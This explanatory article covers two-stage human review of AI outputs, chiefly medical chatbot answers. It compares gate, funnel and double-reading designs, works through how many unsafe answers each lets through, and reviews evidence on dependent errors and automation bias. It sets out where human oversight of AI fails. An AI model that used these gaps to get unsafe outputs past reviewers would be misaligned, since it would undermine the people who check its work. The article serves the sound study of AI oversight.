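# Two-stage human review of AI outputs and the failures between its stages

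## What two-stage review is and why it is used

In two-stage human review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a person without deep training in the subject first reads an output and judges whether it could do harm. A specialist then reads all or part of it and judges whether it is correct and good enough. The outputs are mostly text, such as a chatbot's reply to a patient, a recommendation to renew a prescription, or notes on a meeting between a parole officer and a client. Large language models, programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, now produce much of this material, and their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones.

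### One answer, two readers

An invented case, based on a real failure, shows how the two stages work. A woman takes spironolactone tablets for heart failure. A walk-in clinic prescribes her trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a bladder infection, and she asks a health chatbot whether she can take both. The chatbot says yes, most people can, and tells her to drink plenty of water, finish the course, and call a doctor if a rash appears.

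A general nurse reads the reply first and checks whether it tells the woman to stop her heart medicine, double a dose, or wait out a symptom that needs an ambulance. It does none of these, and the line about the rash is sensible, so the nurse passes it. A pharmacologist, an expert in how medicines act, reads it next and objects to the first word, because both drugs make the body hold on to potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The pharmacologist rewrites the answer to tell her to speak to the prescriber before the first dose and ask about another antibiotic.

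A nurse from a heart ward might well have caught this drug interaction, and a clinical pharmacist would probably have stepped in before treatment began. The language models tested in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* failed to identify it. They also missed 24–30% of the combinations in the "avoid" category. Models improve fast, so such percentages date quickly. The pattern in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* may last longer. Models did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines that appeared after their training ended.

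The nurse checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and the pharmacologist checked whether it was right and complete. An answer can pass one check and fail the other. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a language model's draft. The surgeons then rated each other's answers separately for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm. One question was whether a patient could take blood-pressure medicine on the day of surgery. The study gives an answer that told the patient to follow the doctor's instructions carefully as an example of low completeness. That answer would alarm nobody, but it doesn't tell the patient whether to take the medicine.

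### Why split the questions

The main reason for two-stage review is that specialists are scarce. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians*, from the trade publisher Becker's. The surgeons in the cataract study took 28 seconds on average to check a draft and edit it where they saw fit. At that pace, checking one answer a week for each of those people would take about 45,000 doctors working full time. Pharmacists are stretched even without chatbot answers to check. In China, where national standards make them the main reviewers of prescriptions, rising volumes leave them limited time to check doses and interactions, according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*.

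The other reason is that some dangers are visible without special training. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians judged chatbot replies and could tag problems such as missing warnings. In one example, a parent asks about a child's fever, and the reply leaves out that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. Most nurses would notice that omission at once. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that nurse educators or patient counsellors could check model answers first and send only the risky or ambiguous ones to doctors.

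*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, raises a serious objection to this. With older, narrower AI tools, a person could check whether a score or classification made sense in context. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so to find an error, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out afresh. The paper concludes that organisations cannot have both the full time savings of automation and the full safety of human judgment. The objection fits the potassium case exactly, since the nurse would have needed the pharmacologist's knowledge to see anything wrong, but it fits the case of the feverish baby much less well. The usefulness of the first stage depends largely on how many of a system's dangerous errors a first-stage reviewer can see.

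A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that the reviewer passes. A nurse who flags 7 of 10 unsafe answers and passes 81 of 90 safe ones has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Raising one usually lowers the other. A nurse who flagged every answer that mentions two medicines would have caught the spironolactone reply, but would also have sent the pharmacologist a large number of harmless ones.

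Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough, lowers sensitivity at both stages. When the eye surgeons could edit drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One of them would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, found one week in the draft, and left it: "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong." The habit did no obvious damage there, since the surgeons' colleagues rated the edited drafts above the answers written from scratch, but it can do a lot when the machine is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that seemed to come from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced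 radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic. Still, expertise reduced the effect without removing it, which is a reason not to assume that the specialist will catch every error.

### Gate, funnel and double reading

In a handoff, one reviewer passes a case to the next, along with its information and the responsibility for it. Escalation is a first reviewer's decision to send a case for closer or more expert review. Every two-stage design has handoffs, but only some depend on escalation.

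In a gate design, the nurse reads every answer, the pharmacologist reads every answer that the nurse has passed, and the organisation releases only what both have passed, so the spironolactone reply never reaches the woman. The specialist's workload barely shrinks, because most answers are fine and the nurse passes them on. Utah's pilots for prescription refills begin with something close to a gate. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the state's Office of AI Policy, an AI tool recommends renewing a prescription that a physician has already written, and the recommendation goes to a pharmacist only after a review, which another physician may carry out.

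In a funnel design, the nurse still reads every reply, but the pharmacologist sees only the ones the nurse flags, and the rest go out. The spironolactone reply does reach the woman under this design, because the nurse saw nothing to flag and no one else checked it. Most proposals for checking AI at scale are funnels, including the nurse-educator idea. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue for a steep funnel, in which people see only high-risk or unresolved cases. They reason that errors differ enormously in importance and that too many false alarms wear reviewers down, but theirs is a position paper with no trial behind the claim. Utah's refill pilots become funnels in their second phase, when the tool sends refills straight to the pharmacist, who can escalate any of them to a physician.

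A second review can also lead to more approvals. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that physicians at Doctronic, the company running Utah's first refill pilot, agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended over five months. When they asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case and mostly thought the request unnecessary. Between them, the physicians judged 97% of the renewals appropriate. The sample was small and the physicians were the company's own, but the main effect of the second review was to approve more cases.

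In double reading, two reviewers judge the same case, ideally without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagree, a third person or a panel settles it, a step known as arbitration. For example, if the nurse passes the spironolactone reply and the pharmacologist rejects it, their disagreement flags the reply. This is the most expensive design. The readers usually have the same training and answer the same question, as two radiologists do with one mammogram. Utah's acne pilot uses a similar approach. An app from Nolla Health chooses a cream or gel, and in the first stage two independent physicians must both approve each prescription.

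The designs also differ in what the second reviewer learns from receiving a case. In a gate, the pharmacologist knows that a colleague has already found the answer safe, and may be less careful. In a funnel, the pharmacologist knows that a colleague was worried. A blind second reader doesn't know what the first reader decided. How much protection each design provides depends heavily on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes and whether they mean the same thing by "unsafe".

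Working systems rarely follow a single pattern. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on a cataract chatbot that ran for 24 weeks at an Indian eye hospital. The software sent medical questions to the operating doctor and logistical ones to a patient coordinator. If the doctor had not responded within three hours, the case automatically went to a second doctor as well. The doctors also passed some simple medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to the coordinators.

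### Before release, after release, in training

Review can happen at three points, and the same two people do different work at each. In *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) distinguish human-in-the-loop review, in which staff check an output and decide whether to use it, from human-on-the-loop review, in which the system acts first and staff check its work afterwards.

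Checking outputs before release is the stricter arrangement. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes Google's version, in which the AI interviews the patient but must not offer a diagnosis or a plan. A primary care physician then reviews the case, edits the proposed advice and authorises its release. The cataract chatbot used an intermediate arrangement. It replied in about nine seconds with an answer marked as unverified, and a doctor then answered the question "Is the answer accurate and complete?"

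Poursoltan and colleagues point out that no clinician is present in each conversation with a patient-facing system, and that reading every reply before release may not be feasible. Both points apply fully to a chatbot with millions of users, so reviewers check a sample after release. Utah's acne pilot moves from review before release to review afterwards. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, then at least 10% every month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between app and physicians and no missed "hard stops", the cases that must go to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare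 Pilots* (2026).

Outside medicine, the nonprofit Recidiviz does much the same with software that writes up parole officers' meetings. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes reviewers reading every output at first, then 10% plus everything flagged, and checking more heavily again if errors spike. An organisation can use sampling to estimate how often its system goes wrong, but sampling does little for the person who got the wrong answer. An acne cream that irritates the skin can wait a week for a reviewer, whereas dangerous potassium levels can build up within days.

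The third point is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers score or rank a model's answers, developers train a second program to predict those judgments, and then they adjust the model so that its answers earn better predicted scores. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as a proposed use of expert evaluations, alongside review in the clinic. Patients don't act on training examples, so a single mistake harms no one directly. But if a nurse and a pharmacologist both approve the spironolactone reply in training, they make the model more likely to give that reply, and similar ones, to everyone who asks.

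Corrections can feed back into a system without retraining. At the eye hospital, answers that other staff had checked entered the chatbot's reference material only after a senior surgeon reviewed them. The surgeon accepted 205, editing 104 of those, and rejected 85. That means about two thirds were changed or rejected on second review, though some of the rejected answers may only have been too specific to one patient to reuse.

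### Older models and thin evidence

Other fields used two-stage review before AI. Medicine uses a funnel, in which a family doctor sees every patient and refers the few who need it to a specialist. Online platforms sort content moderators into tiers, where front-line staff apply written rules to posts and pass the hard ones to people who know the law, the language or the policy better. Publishing works more like a gate, where an editor and a fact-checker must both clear an article before it runs.

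Few studies test two-stage review directly. The literature lacks a study in which a generalist and then a specialist read the same AI outputs while researchers count the known errors each one misses. Sharma and colleagues suggest tiered review, but their evidence that it is feasible comes from nurses who answered patients in chat groups with no language model involved. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a framework in which operators watch single outputs and domain experts review borderline cases, but they write that the conditions for effective oversight are still not understood.

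Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from similar practices, such as double reading in cancer screening, shift changes in hospitals, and the checking of legal drafts. None of these exactly matches the case of the nurse and the pharmacologist. Two radiologists have the same training and answer the same question, and when a night nurse hands over a ward, the patients can speak up for themselves.

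## How much protection a second reviewer adds

Suppose the health chatbot writes 10,000 answers and 100 of them are unsafe. The nurse reads them first and flags 80% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones. The pharmacologist flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that both reviewers mean the same thing by "unsafe" and that their mistakes are independent, so the pharmacologist is no more likely to misjudge an answer because the nurse did. Independence is probably false in practice, but assuming it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

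### The same two reviewers in a gate and in a funnel

The nurse's results are the same under either design. The nurse flags 80 of the 100 unsafe answers and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, 575 in all, and passes the other 9,425, of which 20 are unsafe.

In a gate design, the organisation blocks the 575 answers the nurse flagged, and the pharmacologist reads the other 9,425. The pharmacologist catches 18 of the 20 unsafe answers, so 2 get out, and also flags 2% of the 9,405 safe ones, about 188. Adding the nurse's 495 brings the total of safe answers blocked to about 683.

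In a funnel design, the 9,425 answers that the nurse did not flag go out without a second review, including 20 unsafe ones. The pharmacologist reads only the 575 flagged answers, confirms 72 of the 80 unsafe ones and wrongly clears 8, so 28 unsafe answers go out in total. The pharmacologist also clears about 485 of the 495 safe answers that the nurse flagged, which leaves about 10 safe answers blocked.

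| Arrangement | Unsafe answers released | Safe answers blocked | Answers the specialist reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer alone, every flag blocks | 20 | 495 | 0 |
| Specialist alone | 10 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Gate | 2 | 683 | 9,425 |
| Funnel | 28 | 10 | 575 |

The funnel releases more unsafe answers than the nurse would alone, because the pharmacologist reviews only the answers the nurse flagged and sometimes mistakenly clears an unsafe one. The pharmacologist also clears 485 harmless answers that the nurse flagged, so they reach patients. That may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't catch the unsafe answers the nurse missed.

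A pharmacologist who never made a mistake would reduce the gate's escapes from 2 to 0, but the funnel's only from 28 to 20, because the funnel never sends the pharmacologist the 20 unsafe answers that the nurse passed. The average also doesn't show which unsafe answers the nurse misses. If 10 of the 100 involve drug interactions that a general nurse can't recognize, as with the spironolactone reply, the funnel releases all 10, however good the nurse is at spotting everything else.

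The funnel is attractive because it takes much less of the pharmacologist's time, as the last column shows. At the 28 seconds per draft that the cataract surgeons took, the gate needs about 73 hours and the funnel about four and a half.

The gate also gives the specialist a harder job, because only about 1 in 470 of the answers in its pile is unsafe, against about 1 in 7 in the funnel's. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) drew on studies in which industrial inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects. Poor results were associated with defect rates of 1% or less, passive inspection, and looking for several kinds of defect at once. A pharmacologist reading thousands of mostly safe answers works under all of those conditions, so a 90% detection rate is probably too high. At 60%, the gate would release 8 unsafe answers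 instead of 2.

### Approval by both or by either

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the general form of this choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They modelled organisations that must accept or reject good and bad projects using evaluators who make mistakes. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one evaluator and then a second approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can still go to the other, and one approval is enough.

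If each evaluator approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so the polyarchy rejects fewer good projects but accepts more bad ones. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are, how well the evaluators tell them from good ones, and how much is lost by accepting a bad project compared with rejecting a good one.

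Unlike the gate, which is a hierarchy, the funnel is a polyarchy, though it may not look like one on an organisation chart with the expert at the top. In the funnel, an answer goes out if the nurse passes it or, failing that, if the pharmacologist does. An unsafe answer therefore has a 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%, chance of going out, which gives the same 28 escapes as before.

Compared with the funnel, the gate stops 26 more unsafe answers and blocks about 673 more safe ones, or about 26 safe answers for each unsafe one stopped. It also takes 8,850 more specialist readings, about 340 for each unsafe answer stopped. If an unsafe release does more than 26 times the harm of a wrongly blocked answer, the gate is better before counting the specialist's time. That condition seems clearly met for dangerous potassium levels, but much less clearly for advice about skin cream. Blocking an answer also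 does less harm when a reviewer can correct it and send it a little late.

Sah and Stiglitz's logic also applies to how strict each reviewer should be. A nurse whose pass is final should flag more readily than one whose passes are also checked by a pharmacologist, so an organisation that moves from a gate to a funnel should change its instructions to first reviewers.

### When both reviewers make the same mistake

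The gate's 2 escapes come from multiplying 20% by 10%, which is only correct if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Dependence is how much one reviewer's mistake raises the chance that the next reviewer makes the same one. Swain and Guttmann had to estimate it numerically because nuclear plants rely on people checking each other's work. They wrote that independence between a worker and a checker is "most unusual".

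Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the formulas for the second reviewer's miss rate on cases that the first reviewer has already missed, where N is the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate. With N = 0.1 and 20 unsafe answers getting past the nurse, the gate performs as follows.

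| Dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | With N = 0.1 | Unsafe answers released by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 2.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 4.6 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Each formula raises the miss rate from N toward 1, by a twentieth of the difference for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. With low dependence, a miss rate of 0.1 rises by a twentieth of the remaining 0.9, to 0.145, and 20 × 0.145 is 2.9.

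The fractions are judgment calls. Swain and Guttmann tried a logarithmic scale but dropped it because it made joint errors look implausibly rare. They also dropped a scale with roughly equal steps because it put even "low" dependence too far from no dependence. They called the values they chose interim. Yang and Park point out that these values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have still applied them unchanged for more than four decades.

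Yang and Park also tried to estimate dependence from data, using student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, failing the first moved the miss rate on the second 20% to 100% of the way to certainty, above the 5% that defines low dependence and the 14% that defines moderate dependence. These estimates are shaky because each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and every pair in the calculation had at least one joint failure, which pushes the estimates up. They also come from one person's successive actions, not from one person checking another. The formulas are best treated as a way to see how fast protection shrinks as dependence increases.

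It is hard to say which row fits a nurse and a pharmacologist. For repeated checks of routine work, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence, so that a second checker misses about half of what the first one missed, and they count no benefit from a third. They reason that later checkers don't expect to find anything wrong. But they also say that dependence grows with similarity in training, status and responsibility, and a generalist and a specialist differ in all of these. The pharmacologist may even do best on the answers the nurse can't judge, and would then miss fewer than 10% of the errors the nurse missed. The handbook doesn't cover that possibility because it deals only with positive dependence.

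Missing information reduces the protection a second reviewer adds. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a firm that prepares tax returns. If a client hands over a false but believable record of expenses, the firm will carry the error into the return however good its arithmetic is. A pharmacologist who sees the chatbot's reply but not the woman's list of medicines is in the same position.

The formulas also do not distinguish between two causes of dependence that have different limits. One is shared difficulty, where some unsafe answers are hard for anyone to spot. The pharmacologist reading alone would miss 10 of the 100 unsafe answers, so even if the nurse's 20 misses included all 10, only 10 would escape the gate. The other cause is deference, where the nurse's approval makes the pharmacologist less careful. Only deference, or something like it, can push the number above 10. The rows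 for high and complete dependence, with 11 and 20 escapes, therefore describe a gate that performs worse than the pharmacologist alone.

An old factory experiment reported by Swain and Guttmann gives a rough idea of how much shared difficulty can matter. Inspectors of electronic assemblies found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. If the second inspection had been independent of the first, it would have found 45% of the remaining defects, or about 25% of the total instead of 15%. It missed about 73% of the remaining defects, which is about 39% of the way from the 55% expected under independence to 100%. The same shift would put the gate's escapes at about 9. Deference is an unlikely explanation, because the inspectors were experienced, knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Some of the defects were probably harder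 to see.

Dependence does much less damage in a funnel, where the pharmacologist never reads the unsafe answers that the nurse passed. The number of those answers stays at 20. The number of flagged unsafe answers that the pharmacologist wrongly clears falls from 8 to 4 under high dependence, because a reviewer influenced by a colleague's flag is more likely to agree with it.

### What double checks achieve on hospital wards

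In many hospitals, a second nurse checks medicines before they are given, so wards offer some of the best evidence on whether a second person catches the first one's errors. The most useful study was in a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded what each child received and how any double check was done. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the children's charts to find errors.

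Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines, meaning the nurses were not to tell each other the details before or during the check. Of the 3,563 doses that required one, 3,296 (92.5%) got what the researchers called a primed double check, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. Only 36 (1%) got an independent check.

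The double checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The rates are high partly because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. After adjustment for the patient, the nurse and the circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). That range includes both a useful benefit and a modest harm. The comparison group was small, at 231 doses, and doses weren't randomly assigned to it.

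Double checks looked more effective when nurses chose to do them. A double check was optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, and nurses did one for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and their adjusted odds of an error were 0.71 times as high (0.54 to 0.95). Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they knew when they were unsure. But nurses who weren't multitasking were also more likely to ask, and they may have made fewer mistakes anyway. An observational study can't fully separate those explanations.

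The second nurse spent 6.4 minutes on each check, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, put the annual cost at about £1.3 million. Westbrook (2026), who led the Sydney study, has since argued in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that mandatory double-checking is a low-value task that hospitals could remove.

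The Sydney results are strong evidence against relying on primed checks, but they include so few independent checks that they provide very little evidence on whether a properly independent check works. Experiments provide a little more evidence. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulated patient case and randomly assigned pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found errors, against 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs. The relative improvement was large, but two thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed.

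In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the observers counted 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

Reviews of the wider literature are no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers 13 studies. Of the three good-quality studies, as summarised by Halligan and colleagues, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rules. A separate review of nine studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, found no case in which two people detected errors better than one.

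Independent checks are so rare partly because hospital policies often don't explain them. Of the 82 English hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues examined, 52 required independent checks but only 21 explained how to do one or why it mattered. A medication safety officer told them that a nurse will typically ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a record of a check doesn't show that the second nurse did any independent thinking.

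Two nurses checking a dose have similar training and can compare the syringe with a prescription. A nurse and a pharmacologist reviewing a chatbot's answer have different training, which should help them catch errors, but they usually have no answer key, which should make errors harder to catch. The priming problem is almost the same, because in a gated review the pharmacologist knows the nurse's verdict and both reviewers start from the chatbot's answer. Under one of the English policies, a second checker does the calculation before confirming the first person's answer. A pharmacologist could similarly answer the patient's question before reading the chatbot's reply, but that would use up most of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

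### Whether another checker can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites can leave them less secure. One of the new guards might be working for the thieves. Guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully, which he called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

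A second reviewer can introduce a failure by talking the first one out of a correct objection. In the experiment by Douglass and colleagues, some second nurses falsely reassured a first nurse who had raised a concern. The 8 unsafe answers that the pharmacologist clears in the funnel are the same kind of failure.

Swain and Guttmann describe a clear case of shirking at an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque, the twisting force for a fastener, and then watch the assembler apply it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the torque, and the assembler tightened the fastener while looking back at the inspector instead of at the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. The check was credited with catching 90% of errors, and anyone who believed that figure would have underestimated the chance of a bad fastener tenfold. *Double checking medicines*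 (2008), which drew on 991 hospital error reports and 40 interviews, also found that errors got through despite double checks.

The worked example shows how overcompensation could happen. A manager who sees unsafe releases fall from 20 to 2 might use the chatbot five times as much. If dependence is actually moderate, the gate lets through 4.6 unsafe answers per 10,000, or about 23 in 50,000. That is more than the 20 the nurse alone released at the old volume, although patients would also be getting five times as many answers.

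Sagan's argument has opponents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and credited overlapping human checks with part of the ships' good safety record. Crew members with different jobs watched the same flight deck, and even junior sailors could stop operations when they saw a danger. This is close to a gate whose reviewers have different views of the same output, the arrangement most likely to keep dependence between them low.

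The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, accepts that good studies are scarce, but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should go on using independent checks selectively. Little evidence contradicts its case for selective use. A British study in the ISRCTN trial register is assessing whether wards can cut routine double checks, in preparation for a full randomised trial.

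Decades earlier, Swain and Guttmann had called it a misconception that a worker who expects a check will become so careless that the plant would be better off without the checker. For that to happen, the worker would have to make more additional errors than the checker removes, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the work they covered.

The worked example shows when they are right. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the nurse could pass everything unread and the gate would still release only the 10 unsafe answers that the pharmacologist misses, half as many as an attentive nurse would release alone. With moderate dependence, the nurse's sensitivity would have to fall from 80% to below about 13% before the gate did worse than an attentive nurse alone. With high dependence, it would only have to fall below about 64%, a drop of 16 points. The most experienced radiologists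 in the mammogram experiment lost 37 percentage points of accuracy when an AI suggestion misled them. That loss didn't come from knowing that a colleague would check their work, but it shows that reviewers' performance can fall by much more than 16 points.

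## The first check: what a generalist can judge about safety

The nurse in the worked example caught 80% of the unsafe answers. A real first reviewer's catch rate depends on what they see, which dangers they look for, which verdicts they can give and how much time they have.

### From opening an answer to giving a verdict

The reviewer reads the answer first but needs more than that to judge whether it is safe. The chatbot told the woman with the bladder infection to drink plenty of water. That suits most people with a bladder infection, but doctors ask some heart-failure patients to limit their fluids, and a nurse who sees only the reply can't tell whether she has heart failure. The nurse also needs the question, the rest of the conversation and, if the organisation holds one, the patient's list of medicines and conditions.

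*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes a screen that Google's researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians for doctors who oversee the company's medical chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). The screen shows the patient's complaint at the top, the full conversation on the left, a structured summary in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The physicians wanted the conversation as well as the summary, and one test case shows why. AMIE's summary missed the patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, and a doctor who read only the summary would have had no reason to object.

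Next the reviewer goes through a list of dangers, such as the changes to medicines and played-down emergencies that the nurse looked for in the spironolactone reply. The list should also cover whether the answer discourages a visit to a doctor and whether the system should be advising this patient, since many systems exclude pregnancy or mental illness. A nurse can judge all of this by reading the exchange, without knowing how any particular drug works.

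Reviewers who can only pass or block will block answers that need just one more sentence, so it helps if they can also edit. Editing is risky in a funnel, though, because no specialist reads the new wording once the nurse passes it. Escalation suits answers where the nurse has spotted something worrying. A fifth verdict, "cannot judge", suits answers where the nurse has spotted nothing worrying but knows the subject is beyond their training, as with the spironolactone reply. Without this verdict, the nurse must either pass an answer they don't understand or raise an alarm they can't explain, and passing is easier. AMIE's overseeing doctors had a similar option, as they could ask for a follow-up consultation if the AI's findings looked poorly supported.

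The time available limits how much of this a reviewer can do. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or stop the conversation and take over. Reading goes much faster. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed doctors at a Dutch university hospital where software drafted replies and a doctor had to review each one before it was sent. Doctors who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds from opening the patient's message to starting the reply, and another 74 seconds to finish it. Those who began with a blank page took 34 and 88 seconds, so the totals were almost the same.

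At 53 seconds each, the 10,000 answers in the worked example would take the nurse about 147 hours, whether the review is set up as a gate or a funnel. In under a minute, a reviewer can compare a 50-word draft with a short list of dangers, but has little time to search the patient's record or look up a drug interaction.

### Dangers that show on the page

A generalist can spot some dangers from an answer's wording, or from a mismatch between the answer and an obviously serious symptom, but spotting others requires knowing what a correct answer would contain. The examples in this table are invented.

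| Problem | Example | Would a general nurse notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing emergency advice | Chest pain and sweating, with advice to rest | Yes |
| Instruction to stop a medicine | "Leave off the blood thinner until the bruises fade" | Yes |
| Gross dosing error | Ten times the usual dose of paracetamol | Usually, for common drugs |
| Plausible wrong dose | The normal adult dose, for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly | Rarely |
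| Omitted exception | Two drugs that most people can combine, but not this patient | Rarely |

The instruction to stop the blood thinner may be right, but to flag it the nurse only needs to know that a chatbot shouldn't give it unchecked. Nothing about the plausible wrong dose would alert the nurse, because it is the number on the packet.

A test case in *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two groups. A 68-year-old woman with heart failure has yellow-tinted vision, vomiting and palpitations. She takes the heart drugs digoxin and amiodarone, a diuretic whose dose her doctors recently raised, and an antibiotic she started on her own for a cold. Her potassium is low. The symptoms fit digoxin poisoning, which low potassium and amiodarone can both bring on. A general nurse might not work that out, but would probably still reject an answer that blamed the cold and advised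 rest, because an elderly heart patient with palpitations needs to see a doctor that day. By contrast, the woman with the bladder infection had no symptoms of high potassium when she asked her question. A generalist can often recognise harm that is already under way, but is much less likely to recognise that an answer is about to cause harm.

An answer that is incomplete but puts nobody at risk, like the one about blood-pressure medicine before cataract surgery, should pass the first check.

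### Google's simulation, in which a doctor approved every message

AMIE's 2025 trial was a simulation with 60 written scenarios. Actors played each patient three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in the United States often work under a doctor's supervision. AMIE and the clinicians had to take the patient's history without giving individual medical advice, which the researchers defined as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests or referral, tailored to the patient. A separate AI program checked each of AMIE's replies for such advice and could rewrite it up to three times before the patient saw it.

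The interviewer then wrote a summary and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. One of 20 experienced primary care doctors read the case and edited whatever seemed wrong, without knowing whether a person or a machine had done the interview. The doctor then approved the message or asked for a follow-up. The researchers told these doctors to act as if they would be held responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 other primary care doctors rated the results.

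AMIE and the clinicians mostly followed the ban on individual advice. Raters found none in 90% of AMIE's conversations, 92% of those with nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and 72% of those with early-career doctors. One clinician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on the way and that her dose needed adjusting, before the overseeing doctor had seen the case. Doctors are used to telling patients what they think, so the early-career doctors' lower score may reflect habit more than ability. The rule was also harder to apply than it sounds, as three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations for individual advice agreed on only 80% of them.

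The overseeing doctors approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. In 55% of scenarios they saw no clinically significant reason to change it. Their edits often added an urgent test or a higher level of care, and they were consistently able to correct details that AMIE had invented. A first reviewer with a list of dangers would do roughly the same work.

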